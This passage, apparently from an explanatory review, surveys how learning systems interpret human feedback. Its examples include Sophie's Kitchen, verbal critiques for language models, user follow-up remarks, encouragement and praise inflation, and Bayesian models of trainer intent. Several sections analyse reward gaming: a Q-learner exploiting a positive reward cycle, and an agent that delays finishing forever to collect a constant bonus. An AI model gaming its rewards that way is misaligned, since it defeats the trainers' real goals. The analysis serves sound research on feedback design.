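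The argument is stronger for the bowl than for the tray. The tray isn't needed until the batter is ready, so a robot that is doing everything right may return to the shelf while the tray is still there and empty. A player who then rewards the tray could be praising the robot for coming back. The instructions were also a little ambiguous, since they described a click on an object as telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", without specifying whether that meant a past or future action. But many players said in interviews that they had used object rewards to show the robot what to use next, or had tried to and found that it "didn't seem to work", which supports the researchers' interpretation. Many players used these rewards less as training went on.

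### What the algorithm learned instead

The robot used *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After every action, it updates the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor (0.75 in this game), and α is the learning rate (0.3). The formula updates the value of the action the robot has just taken. It has no term for an action the robot is about to take.

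Suppose that all the estimates are 0, and the robot picks up the eggs and puts them back on the shelf. A player then clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take this next". Ignoring a small penalty that the game adds at each step, the value of putting the eggs back rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. The next time the robot picks up the eggs, the value of doing so rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, because putting them back now has a positive value. At the starting position, picking up the eggs now has a higher value than picking up the bowl. If the player sends +1 on the bowl each time the robot puts the eggs back, this creates a positive reward cycle.

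Correcting for people's reaction times, as COACH does, would make this worse, because it would credit an action even further from the one the player has in mind.

### A separate button for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal then let players send a second kind of message. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it, which meant "pay attention to this". The robot waited 1.5 seconds for such a message before each action. If one arrived, the robot chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Otherwise it chose as before. Guidance affected which action the robot tried, but the robot still estimated how good the action was from the rewards that followed, so it could recover from bad advice.

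A second paper by Thomaz and Breazeal, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), reports that guidance significantly improved several measures of learning. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), gives the figures. Players who could send both guidance and rewards needed 49% fewer attempts and 55% fewer actions to teach the task than players who could only send rewards. Their robots failed 38% fewer times and visited about half as many different states. Thomaz also followed a strict routine to train 20 robots on a simplified version of the task, and needed 30% fewer attempts and 39% fewer actions with guidance than without.

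These results show that guidance helps when the algorithm can use it. They don't show how much harm comes from mistaking guidance for reward, because the players with the second button could also send more information than the others. Separating the two effects would require a third group whose right-clicks the algorithm treated as ordinary rewards.

A learner can also show people when it needs guidance. In another version of the game, the robot looked at each object it was considering before it acted, so it spent longer looking around when several actions seemed equally good. Players then gave more guidance when the robot had many options and less when it had few.

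A separate button for guidance is the simplest way to distinguish it from evaluation, because the person indicates which one they mean by choosing a control. The interface needs two controls, and the person has to remember which is which. This particular button could only point to an object, so an instruction like "use the spoon on the bowl" would have to be given in words.

### Three kinds of remark

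When people can give feedback in their own words, they mix evaluation with guidance. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied 104 pairs of people, each made up of a teacher and a learner. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured objects worth between −10 and 10 points each. An object's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its shape determined how many. Only the teacher could see these values. The teacher then sent the learner chat messages, and the pair moved on to a new level with different objects. Each pair played ten levels.

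The researchers sorted the messages into three kinds. Teachers use *evaluative* remarks to judge what the learner did ("Good job"), *imperative* remarks to name something the learner should have done, and *descriptive* remarks to explain what they value. Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of the episodes, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%, with some episodes containing more than one kind. These shares are approximate because they come from an automatic classifier. They also depend on the task, because here a descriptive remark such as "pink is good" is much easier to write than directions for a route around a screen.

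Teachers began mostly with descriptions and moved to evaluation as learners improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers shifted back toward descriptions. Teachers seem to explain when the learner doesn't know what to do, and to say "good" or "bad" once the learner mostly does.

To learn from all three kinds, the researchers' program first gives each remark a *sentiment*, a number for how positive or negative it sounds. It then works out which objects the remark is about, and assumes that

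sentiment ≈ f₁ × w₁ + f₂ × w₂ + …

Each w is the unknown reward the teacher attaches to one kind of object, and each f is that kind's share of the objects in question. Suppose that a learner has just collected two pink squares and two pink circles, and that the top-left corner held four blue squares and a yellow circle. The remarks and sentiments below come from the study.

| Kind of remark | Example | Sentiment | Objects it is about | What the program infers |
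|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | Those the learner collected | 17 ≈ 0.5 × pink square + 0.5 × pink circle |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | Those in the top-left corner | 17 ≈ 0.8 × blue square + 0.2 × yellow circle |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | +13 | Blue squares | 13 ≈ blue square |

The program starts by assuming that every kind of object is worth about 0, and revises these estimates with Bayes' rule after each remark. The praise in the first row raises the estimates for pink squares and pink circles equally, since it doesn't show which the teacher liked. The description alone settles the value of blue squares. With the imperative remark, the program avoids the mistake in Sophie's Kitchen by assigning the positive sentiment to the corner the teacher named, not the one the learner visited.

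The researchers' best program earned 58% of the highest possible score when trained only on descriptions, 50% when trained only on evaluations, and 32% when trained only on imperatives. Imperatives scored lowest because an instruction can be exactly right for one situation but teach little that applies to others. The teacher had named a corner that no longer existed on the next level, and the program could only guess which of the five objects in that corner had made the corner attractive.

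That program also assumed that a teacher who simply wrote "pink circles" was expressing approval, and it lowered its estimates for anything the teacher had not mentioned. With live teachers, it earned 43% of the highest possible score, compared with 35% for a version that used only explicit sentiment. Human learners earned 44%, although they could also see their own scores.

### Critiques and scores on the same task

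*Text2Grad* (2025) points out that turning a remark into a number before training a language model on it loses information, such as where in an answer the error lies. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of the remark they keep, from the full text to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes a method near the full-text end, in which the model trains directly on the remarks and learns which answers go with which remarks.

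*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques with scores on the same tasks. In training, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered a question, received a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and tried again. In the test it had one attempt and no critique, because users want a good answer the first time.

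The researchers used the critiques in three ways. *Plain two-attempt training* included the critique in the prompt for the second attempt and rewarded both attempts. *Feedback modelling* also trained the model to predict the critique of its own answer. *Self-distillation* trained the model to give its second answer on the first attempt, without the critique.

Self-distillation needs a suitable baseline. Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and after the critiques all four second attempts are correct. If the baseline is the average score of the second attempts, each second attempt gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues therefore used the average score of the first attempts as the baseline, which gives each second attempt 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

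| Task (first-attempt results) | Before training | Score only | Critiques, plain two-attempt | Critiques, self-distillation | Critiques, feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 6% | 37% | 35% | 80% | 88% |
| Shortest path | 3% | 39% | 38% | 83% | 91% |
| Binary matrix | 0% | 13% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 38% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 57% |
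| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 3% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| LitBench (stories, marked out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were very large on the puzzles and small in mathematics. In most cases, plain two-attempt training did no better than training on the score alone. The model learned to use a critique when it had one, but this did little to improve its first answers, except on the binary-matrix puzzle.

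Song and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. With self-distillation, the model learned less from these sentences than from the full critiques on both tasks they tried. With plain two-attempt training on Knights and Knaves, the full critiques improved first answers no more than these sentences did. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which trains on critiques and scores together, reports better results than score-only training across eight reasoning tasks.

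Critiques take extra computation because each question needs a critic and a second answer, and here the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner. A critic that can solve the puzzle may pass on part of the solution, so some of the gain probably comes from having a stronger teacher and not from using words. No people wrote critiques in this experiment. A human critic would be slower and sometimes wrong, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are incorrect.

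### Remarks from real users

Evidence on what ordinary users write is more mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had a strong model rewrite a weaker model's answers in response to users' complaints. The rewritten answers were not necessarily better than those the strong model wrote without seeing the complaints. Training on the feedback improved results on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark.

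Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that part of the problem is how researchers measure the benefit of user feedback. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping a cause with its effect, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's comment. With the comment, the larger model fixed 96% of the errors instead of 86%, and the smaller one fixed 78% instead of 43%. With 1,000 comments from real conversations, the share of errors fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

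The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for the real conversations, where an answer counted as fixed if it did what the comment asked. That standard favours a model that has seen the comment. The automatic check also agreed only weakly with a human annotator on the real conversations (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

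The researchers then asked a judge model to choose between the two versions in the real cases where only the version written with the comment had solved the problem. The judge preferred that version in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. In another test, which used planted errors, a model was worse at judging corrections to answers it could not fix on its own. If this holds widely, developers who use a model to decide whether user feedback is helping may discard the comments that contain the most new information.

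Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that many comments express what a particular user wants rather than a general flaw in the answer. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. That comment is useful guidance for the next answer, but the first recipe was a reasonable reply to the original request. When the researchers had a model sort the comments, it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

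### Does "shorter, please" judge the last answer?

If a user asks a chatbot how vaccines work, gets six paragraphs, and replies "shorter, please", the next answer should be shorter. But the reply alone does not show whether six paragraphs were a mistake. They were if the user had asked for two sentences, but not if the user enjoyed the explanation and now wants a version to text to a friend.

Guidance is harder to separate from criticism with a chatbot than with the robot and the empty bowl. Picking up the bowl is a new step, so telling the robot to do it implies nothing about the previous step. But a chatbot's next answer is often a second attempt at the same request, so an instruction for that attempt can easily also be a criticism of the first.

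Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such remarks into a judgement of every word in the previous answer. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up message as if it had been available from the start, and checks how the probability of each word changes:

advantage of a word = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

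The method works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gave "Hey" a probability of 0.4 at the start of an email, but would give it only 0.05 after reading "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", the advantage is ln(0.05/0.4), or about −2.1. Training then makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. In one of the researchers' examples, a user demands a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, then complains about the extra words when the model replies "YES, water is wet". A follow-up on an unrelated subject gives advantages close to 0, so it changes the model very little.

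The open model Qwen3-8B improved on all five reported measures, mostly by one to three percentage points, after training on about 14,000 real conversations that contained feedback. A smaller model gained eight points on a test of general helpfulness but lost about one point on difficult maths and coding questions. Qwen3-8B also lost about half a point on those questions when trained on a random sample of conversations.

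The method suits the complaint about the yes-or-no question, because the user had stated the requirement in advance. If it were applied to the user who wanted a text for a friend, it would make full explanations less likely for other people who ask how vaccines work. Requests for more detail from other users would partly offset this. But readers who were happy with six paragraphs may leave without replying, and the method can't learn from a conversation without a follow-up.

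The same method is safer when each user's remarks change only that user's model. In simulations with a user who liked concise, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and it adapted again when the user's preferences reversed. Kleine Buening and colleagues caution that a user could also steer such a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method does not distinguish harmless requests from manipulative ones.

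*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge model to split each reply into two signals, much as the second button did in Sophie's Kitchen. The judge scores the previous action as +1, 0 or −1 and, if the reply contains a correction, condenses it into a hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" produces a score and a hint. Hints carry more information than scores but are rarer, so the system trains on both. But it generally treats a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction, so "shorter, please" could still count against an answer that the user liked.

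It seems best to treat "shorter, please" as guidance by default. The chatbot can follow it for the rest of the conversation without any training. Developers should count it against the earlier answer only if the user had already asked for brevity or shown in previous conversations that they wanted it. Developers can test separately whether the model should give everyone shorter explanations, by showing both versions to other people who ask the same thing.

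## Encouragement: praise meant to keep the learner trying

The people who taught the robot Sophie to bake a cake also praised it much more than they criticised it. Thomaz and colleagues report that, on average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' initial explanation that players were responding to the robot's improvement.

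Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite an experiment by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which people trained a program to play Tetris. Although the program played terribly, 17% of the trainers kept giving it positive feedback.

### Why praise a robot that is failing?

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players treated the robot as a social being that needed motivation. Players may also have felt bad about giving negative rewards, a motive closer to politeness. In interviews, several gave the more practical reason that they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. This belief fits the payment scheme. Players earned more if the robot baked well at the end, so they had a reason to avoid praise they thought would hold it back.

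The robot's behaviour may have contributed too. A Q-learning robot doesn't react immediately to a positive or negative reward, because a changed estimate affects its choice only when it returns to the same state. Carrying on as before looks normal after praise, but after criticism the robot seems to be ignoring the player, who may then stop criticising. Many players said they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was helping. They gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training.

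Some of the surplus may not be encouragement. A positive reward for the empty bowl counts towards the 69.8%, although it was a suggestion about what to do next. A player who expected a beginner to blunder might also have sincerely rated a small step as good. The percentage combines these motives, so it doesn't measure how much of the praise was meant to keep the robot going.

Eggers and colleagues tested whether a robot's appearance affects how much people praise it. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy, and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. Each person saw four recordings in which the robot had a cute face (large eyes, set low) and four in which it had a plainer one. Half the recordings showed clear failures. On average, people gave the cute robot 2.65 positive signals for each negative one, and the plain robot 1.71. Some people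 encouraged both robots, and one person said the robot "is trying his best".

Differences in how the robots responded can't explain this result, because recordings don't respond to anyone. But the result could be due to chance (p = 0.061, in a one-sided test for an increase), and the ratios varied widely between people. The surplus of praise for both faces is also hard to interpret, because even a failed attempt can contain some good movements.

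### A separate channel for encouragement

If players were using rewards to motivate the robot, giving them another way to motivate it should make the remaining rewards more balanced. Thomaz and colleagues planned a version of the game that separated feedback on the task ("That was good!") from general encouragement ("Doing good Sophie!"). In an early version described by Thomaz and Breazeal, the learning algorithm still treated both as ordinary reward. The researchers added the new channel to find out whether people wanted it.

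In *Teachable Robots* (2008), Thomaz and Breazeal reported that players without a separate channel for encouraging the robot gave about 2.1 positive rewards for every negative one, while players with the channel gave about 1.7. The difference was statistically significant, so the wish to encourage the robot seems to explain part of the surplus of praise. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because players with the channel still gave much more praise than criticism.

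### A robot that takes back its last action

Thomaz and colleagues also proposed making the robot react visibly to criticism. Thomaz tested this in a doctoral thesis with 97 people who played the game online. In one version, the robot learned from rewards in the usual way. In the other, the robot also undid its last action, when possible, after a reward below −0.25. For example, it put down an object it had just picked up or turned back the way it had come. It could not undo using one object on another, such as adding eggs to a bowl.

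| Average per player | Ordinary robot | Robot that undoes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 | 40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 | 12% |

All the reductions except the last were statistically significant. The experiment shows that a better interpretation of criticism can improve learning. The thesis gives no figures for the balance of praise and criticism in the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people criticise more freely when the robot responds. Both groups had the same controls, unlike the groups in the guidance experiment, but some of the benefit may still have come from players changing how they taught when they saw the robot respond.

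### What constant kindness does to a literal learner

Suppose a trainer gives a robot a bonus of 0.2 at every step, whatever it does, to keep it going. Finishing the task earns a further 1 and ends the training session. The robot is one step from finishing, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If it finishes at once, it collects 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. If it never finishes, it collects

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0

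A reward-maximising robot will therefore put off finishing for ever. Even a single wasted step increases its return, since waiting once and then finishing is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, compared with 1.2 for finishing immediately. The trainer could prevent this by raising the prize above 1.8 or cutting the bonus below about 0.11.

Fido's owner created a similar problem by rewarding correct steps. Here the robot earns the bonus even by standing still, so it doesn't need to find a loop of praiseworthy actions.

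Programs that generate their own rewards have the same problem. In adversarial imitation learning, a learner earns reward for behaving so much like an expert that a second program cannot tell them apart. One common formula for this reward is always positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the result "survival bias", in which the learner may circle around collecting reward and never complete its task.

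Constant criticism creates the opposite incentive. If the robot loses 0.2 at every step, wandering forever is worth −2.0. Putting the eggs in the oven, which ends the attempt with a further penalty of 1, is worth −1.2, so a robot that has not yet discovered how to bake the cake does better to fail quickly. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) deliberately used this incentive in a landing task, where an episode usually ends because the learner has succeeded, by making all the rewards negative to discourage delay. It used positive rewards in two tasks of fixed length, where the learner could not affect how many it received.

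Another solution is to let the praise continue after the task is done. If finishing one cake leads to the next, a robot that can finish at every step collects 1.2 each time, for a discounted total of 12, while a robot that dawdles still totals 2.0. Knox and Stone found in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) that people could train a learner that gave substantial weight to future praise when the task continued in this way.

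Eggers and colleagues tried to correct the praise. Their program checks whether a trainer praises poor actions too often and, if so, randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In a small grid game where two thirds of the feedback was positive, it did better than the original algorithm, TAMER, although its score stayed below zero for all ten episodes. But the program identifies poor actions from the game's own reward, and a designer who already has a reliable reward has much less need for the trainer's feedback. The method also treats unearned praise as an error, when the trainer may have meant it as encouragement.

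### Why the bonus disappears in a comparison

The same kindness does no harm when the rater only chooses between two outputs and adds an equal bonus to both, say 0.2, because the bonus cancels out. But raters often give more encouragement to whoever is struggling, and an uneven bonus biases the comparison.

Suppose answer A deserves a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, so the rater has a 73% chance of choosing A. If the rater adds 0.8 to B, the difference shrinks to 0.2, and that chance falls to about 55%. A developer would then conclude that the two answers are almost equally good.

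### What encouragement does to people

Trainers who praise a failing robot may be using a method that works on people. Average results from classrooms suggest that praise does little for achievement, but encouragement is meant to keep people trying, which is a different outcome.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments on this outcome. *Intrinsic motivation* means wanting to do something for its own sake. In a typical experiment, some people receive a reward for working on an interesting puzzle and others do not. The researcher then leaves each person alone with the puzzle and other things to do, and secretly records how long they keep working on it.

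Tangible rewards, such as money or prizes, reduced this free-choice activity (average effect −0.34), while verbal praise increased it (0.33). The −0.34 measures what people chose to do once the rewards had stopped, although Hattie and Timperley quote it as a relationship between rewards and task performance.

The effect of praise on motivation depended on the audience and the wording. It was 0.43 for college students but only 0.11, not statistically significant, for children. In the few experiments that compared styles, praise that only informed people how well they had done increased motivation (0.66). Praise that pressured them, for example by adding that they had done as they should, reduced it (−0.44). Unexpected tangible rewards had almost no effect. Deci and colleagues explain these results by how people seem to interpret the reward. People who expect payment may come to feel that they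 are working for it, while people who receive sincere praise learn that they are competent.

An earlier meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce found much less harm from rewards. Deci and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to that analysis's inclusion of dull tasks, where people have little interest to lose.

### Praise for ability and praise for effort

In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) varied a single sentence of praise. In the first of their six studies, 128 American fifth-graders solved moderately difficult puzzles, and the experimenter told them all they had done very well. Some also heard "You must be smart at these problems", others "You must have worked hard at these problems", and the rest heard nothing more.

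The experimenter then asked the children what kind of problems they wanted to work on. About 67% of those praised for intelligence preferred problems that would let them do well or look smart, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. Most of the children praised for effort wanted problems they could learn from, even if that meant looking less smart.

All the children then tried a much harder set of problems, were told they had done badly, and finished with a set as easy as the first. Those praised for intelligence solved about one problem fewer than they had at the start, while those praised for effort solved about one more. In a later study, children reported their scores anonymously to a pupil at another school. About 38% of those praised for intelligence exaggerated their scores, compared with 13% of those praised for effort.

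Later evidence is less favourable. *You Can't Change Your Basic Ability, but You Work at Things, and That's How We Get Hard Things Done* (Li and Bates, 2019) reports near-replications with 624 pupils in China that found no support for the predicted effects on ability, response to challenge or progress at school. Differences in culture or procedure could explain some of this, but one sentence of praise probably has a smaller and less reliable effect than the original studies suggested.

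### Inflated praise

Adults often praise children who lack confidence more extravagantly. In *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked adults to write what they would say to children described in short stories. About 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, with words such as "incredibly" or "perfect", compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem. Parents showed the same tendency when the researchers observed them at home.

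The researchers then asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 to copy a painting by Van Gogh. Each child received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "incredibly beautiful" or "beautiful", or did not comment on its quality. The children then chose which pictures to copy next, knowing that they would learn more from the difficult ones but also make more mistakes. Inflated praise made children with low self-esteem choose easier pictures than ordinary praise did. It had the opposite effect on children with high self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues think that extravagant praise sets a standard that less confident children fear they cannot keep meeting.

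### Which of these effects could a machine have?

The loss of interest that Deci and colleagues found depends on people asking themselves why they are doing something. An ordinary reinforcement-learning program does not examine its motives in this way. Some programs receive an extra reward, which researchers call a curiosity reward, for exploring unfamiliar states. If a trainer also gives praise, the program adds the value of the praise to the curiosity reward, which stays the same size.

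The children who avoided hard problems were probably protecting a reputation, but a program can avoid them because easy problems bring more reward. Suppose a program chooses its own exercises and receives a reward of 1 for each success. If it solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 30%, it will keep choosing easy ones unless it gives enough weight to the rewards it could get later by improving. Changing the wording of the praise would not help, so the designer would have to reward difficulty or progress instead.

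Inflated praise such as "incredibly beautiful" may frighten an insecure child, but a system that converts remarks into numbers will probably score it higher than "beautiful". If raters inflate their praise for struggling machines, as the adults did for insecure children, some of the highest scores will go to weak work.

The intended benefit of encouragement is the hardest to reproduce. A pupil may give up after a bad mark, but a training program runs for as many attempts as its designers specify, so telling it "don't give up" has no useful effect. An AI agent that stops a long task too early may well continue if a user writes "keep going", but the remark then works as an instruction rather than as encouragement.

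Economists who studied written feedback found that evaluators wrote more positively than they felt, and that recipients expected this kindness and corrected for it. A learner that takes each signal literally doesn't make that correction.

### When praise is cheap, criticism carries more information

A correction for kindness should treat praise and criticism differently. Suppose a trainer praises 90% of correct actions and 50% of incorrect ones, and criticises the rest. If half the learner's actions are correct, 70% of the feedback is positive, close to the figure for Sophie's Kitchen.

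If a trainer praises 90% of correct actions and 50% of wrong ones, and criticizes the rest, criticism is more informative than praise. Before any feedback, an action has a 50% chance of being correct. After praise, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. After criticism, the chance that the action was wrong rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, so criticism moves the estimate more than twice as far. An algorithm that records the signals as +1 and −1 weights them equally, so it learns too much from the praise or too little from the criticism. If a trainer praises everything, as some of those who watched the Tetris program did, praise would not change the estimate at all.

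Criticism still rules out only one action, and Sophie could have up to seven to choose from. Reliable praise for the right action would identify it immediately, so a trainer who praises sparingly can teach a lot with a single "good".

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that criticism concerns both the past action and the trainer's intentions for future ones. Praise marks an action as good, while criticism marks it as bad and also suggests that the learner is now somewhere it should not be.

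How the learner should respond to criticism depends on the task. Sophie's designers had it treat criticism as a request to go back, so it reversed the last action. Thomaz's thesis also describes a physical robot, Leonardo, that learned to press buttons from spoken instructions. Its designers had it treat criticism as an offer to help it finish. When Leonardo demonstrated a task and the teacher replied "Not quite", it stayed where it was and waited for the teacher to lead it through the missing steps. It then stored the completed sequence as a new correct example.

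## How a learner can infer which meaning is intended

Sophie's and Leonardo's designers each decided in advance what criticism meant. A learner can instead estimate the meaning of a signal and the quality of the action together. This is less necessary when raters have separate buttons for guidance or encouragement, but many systems have only one channel for everything a rater wants to communicate.

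### Bayes' rule with two unknowns

Suppose a robot takes a step that has a 50% chance of being right, and its trainer then presses a positive or negative button. The designers have estimated how often trainers have each intention and how often each intention leads to a positive press.

| What the trainer intends | Probability of this intention | Chance of a positive press if the step was right | Chance of a positive press if it was wrong |
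|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Encouragement | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guidance | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only trainers who are evaluating base their presses on whether the last step was right. The table has no separate row for expectation because expectation affects what the trainer counts as right.

The robot doesn't know which row applies, so it averages over them:

P(positive | right) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.815

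P(positive | wrong) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.335

After a positive press, the probability that the step was right is 0.815/(0.815 + 0.335), or 0.71. A robot that took every press as evaluation would calculate 0.90. After a negative press, the probability is 0.185/(0.185 + 0.665), or 0.22, whereas that robot would calculate 0.10.

The same calculation updates the estimate of what the trainer intended. A positive press lowers the probability of evaluation from 60% to 52% and raises the probability of encouragement from 25% to 35%. A negative press raises the probability of evaluation to 71%, because trainers who mean to encourage seldom criticise.

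To judge the last step, the robot needs only the two totals, 0.815 and 0.335. Designers could measure these by recording how often trainers praise steps whose quality the designers know. The list of intentions is useful when the robot has to act on guidance or when circumstances change. For example, if the robot has just failed several times, the designers might raise encouragement to 0.6 and lower evaluation to 0.25. A positive press would then raise the probability that the step was good from 0.5 to only 0.57.

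Designers also have to decide whether the robot should assume that the trainer's intention changes from press to press. Suppose the robot repeats the step ten times and gets ten positive presses. If the trainer forms a new intention each time, the probability that the step is right is over 99.9%. If the trainer has the same intention throughout, it is only 90%, because a trainer who encourages whatever the robot does could easily give ten positive presses. A robot that wrongly assumes changing intentions will therefore be far too confident that the step is right.

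### What silence means

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, applied this kind of inference to silence. In their model, a teacher first judges whether an action was correct, and makes a mistake with probability ε (epsilon). A teacher who thinks it was correct stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. A teacher who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. Therefore

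P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The two values of μ describe the teacher's strategy. The table shows how silence changes the probability that an action was correct, starting from 50%, when ε is 0.1.

| Teacher | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Probability of "correct" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |
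| Responds equally to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

Silence means the action was wrong if the teacher mostly rewards, and right if the teacher mostly punishes. An explicit reward from any of the three teachers raises the probability that the action was correct to 90%, because the factor 1 − μ⁺ appears in the chance of a reward for both correct and incorrect actions and cancels out. The model doesn't account for encouragement, so it treats deliberate praise for a wrong action as the teacher's mistake.

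Loftin and colleagues built two learners on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) needs the teacher's strategy in advance. I-SABL infers it by alternating between two estimates, using its current guess about the correct actions to estimate the strategy and then using the strategy to improve the guess. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

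Here α (alpha) is the weight of explicit feedback. The weight of silence, β (beta), is positive if the teacher seems to mean "right" by it and negative if the teacher seems to mean "wrong".

In the user studies, university students and amateur dog trainers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog had to run towards the correct edge. People mostly rewarded the dog in 125 training sessions, responded to both right and wrong actions in 93, mostly punished the dog in 6, and rarely responded in 3.

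SABL learned the whole task in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward. This version of SABL ignored silence because it assumed that a teacher responds equally often to correct and incorrect actions, so its advantage must have come from how it used explicit feedback. Like the action-signalling learner, it treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct. It also counted only the last signal after each action, which let people correct a mistaken signal, while the numerical learners added all the signals together.

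A second study, with dog trainers only, is the better test of interpreting silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, and SABL in 23%. The two learned the first three quarters of the task about equally fast. I-SABL can infer what a teacher's silence means only after it has learned some correct actions.

The right starting assumption depends on who is teaching. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, repeated the task with paid online workers. The workers responded to both right and wrong actions in about 86% of 519 sessions and mostly rewarded in only 11%. If a teacher responds to both, wrongly assuming that they mostly reward does little harm, because they are rarely silent. It is much worse to assume that a teacher mostly punishes when they mostly reward, because the learner then takes each silence after a mistake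 as approval.

Teachers can also change strategy. In about 7% of sessions in one study, they moved from mostly rewarding correct actions to responding to both correct and incorrect ones. If a teacher stops praising steps the learner has mastered, silence may mean "wrong" early in training and "still right" later. A model with fixed values of μ can't represent this change.

### Every signal as a choice

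Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to interpret feedback. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have consciously considered. The designer specifies the options and a *grounding function*, ψ (psi), which links each option to a way the robot could behave. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

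P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

Here r is the reward the person has in mind, and β now measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the choice.

| Signal | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two clips | The clip itself |
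| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The demonstration itself |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent to fit the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the person expected it to do |

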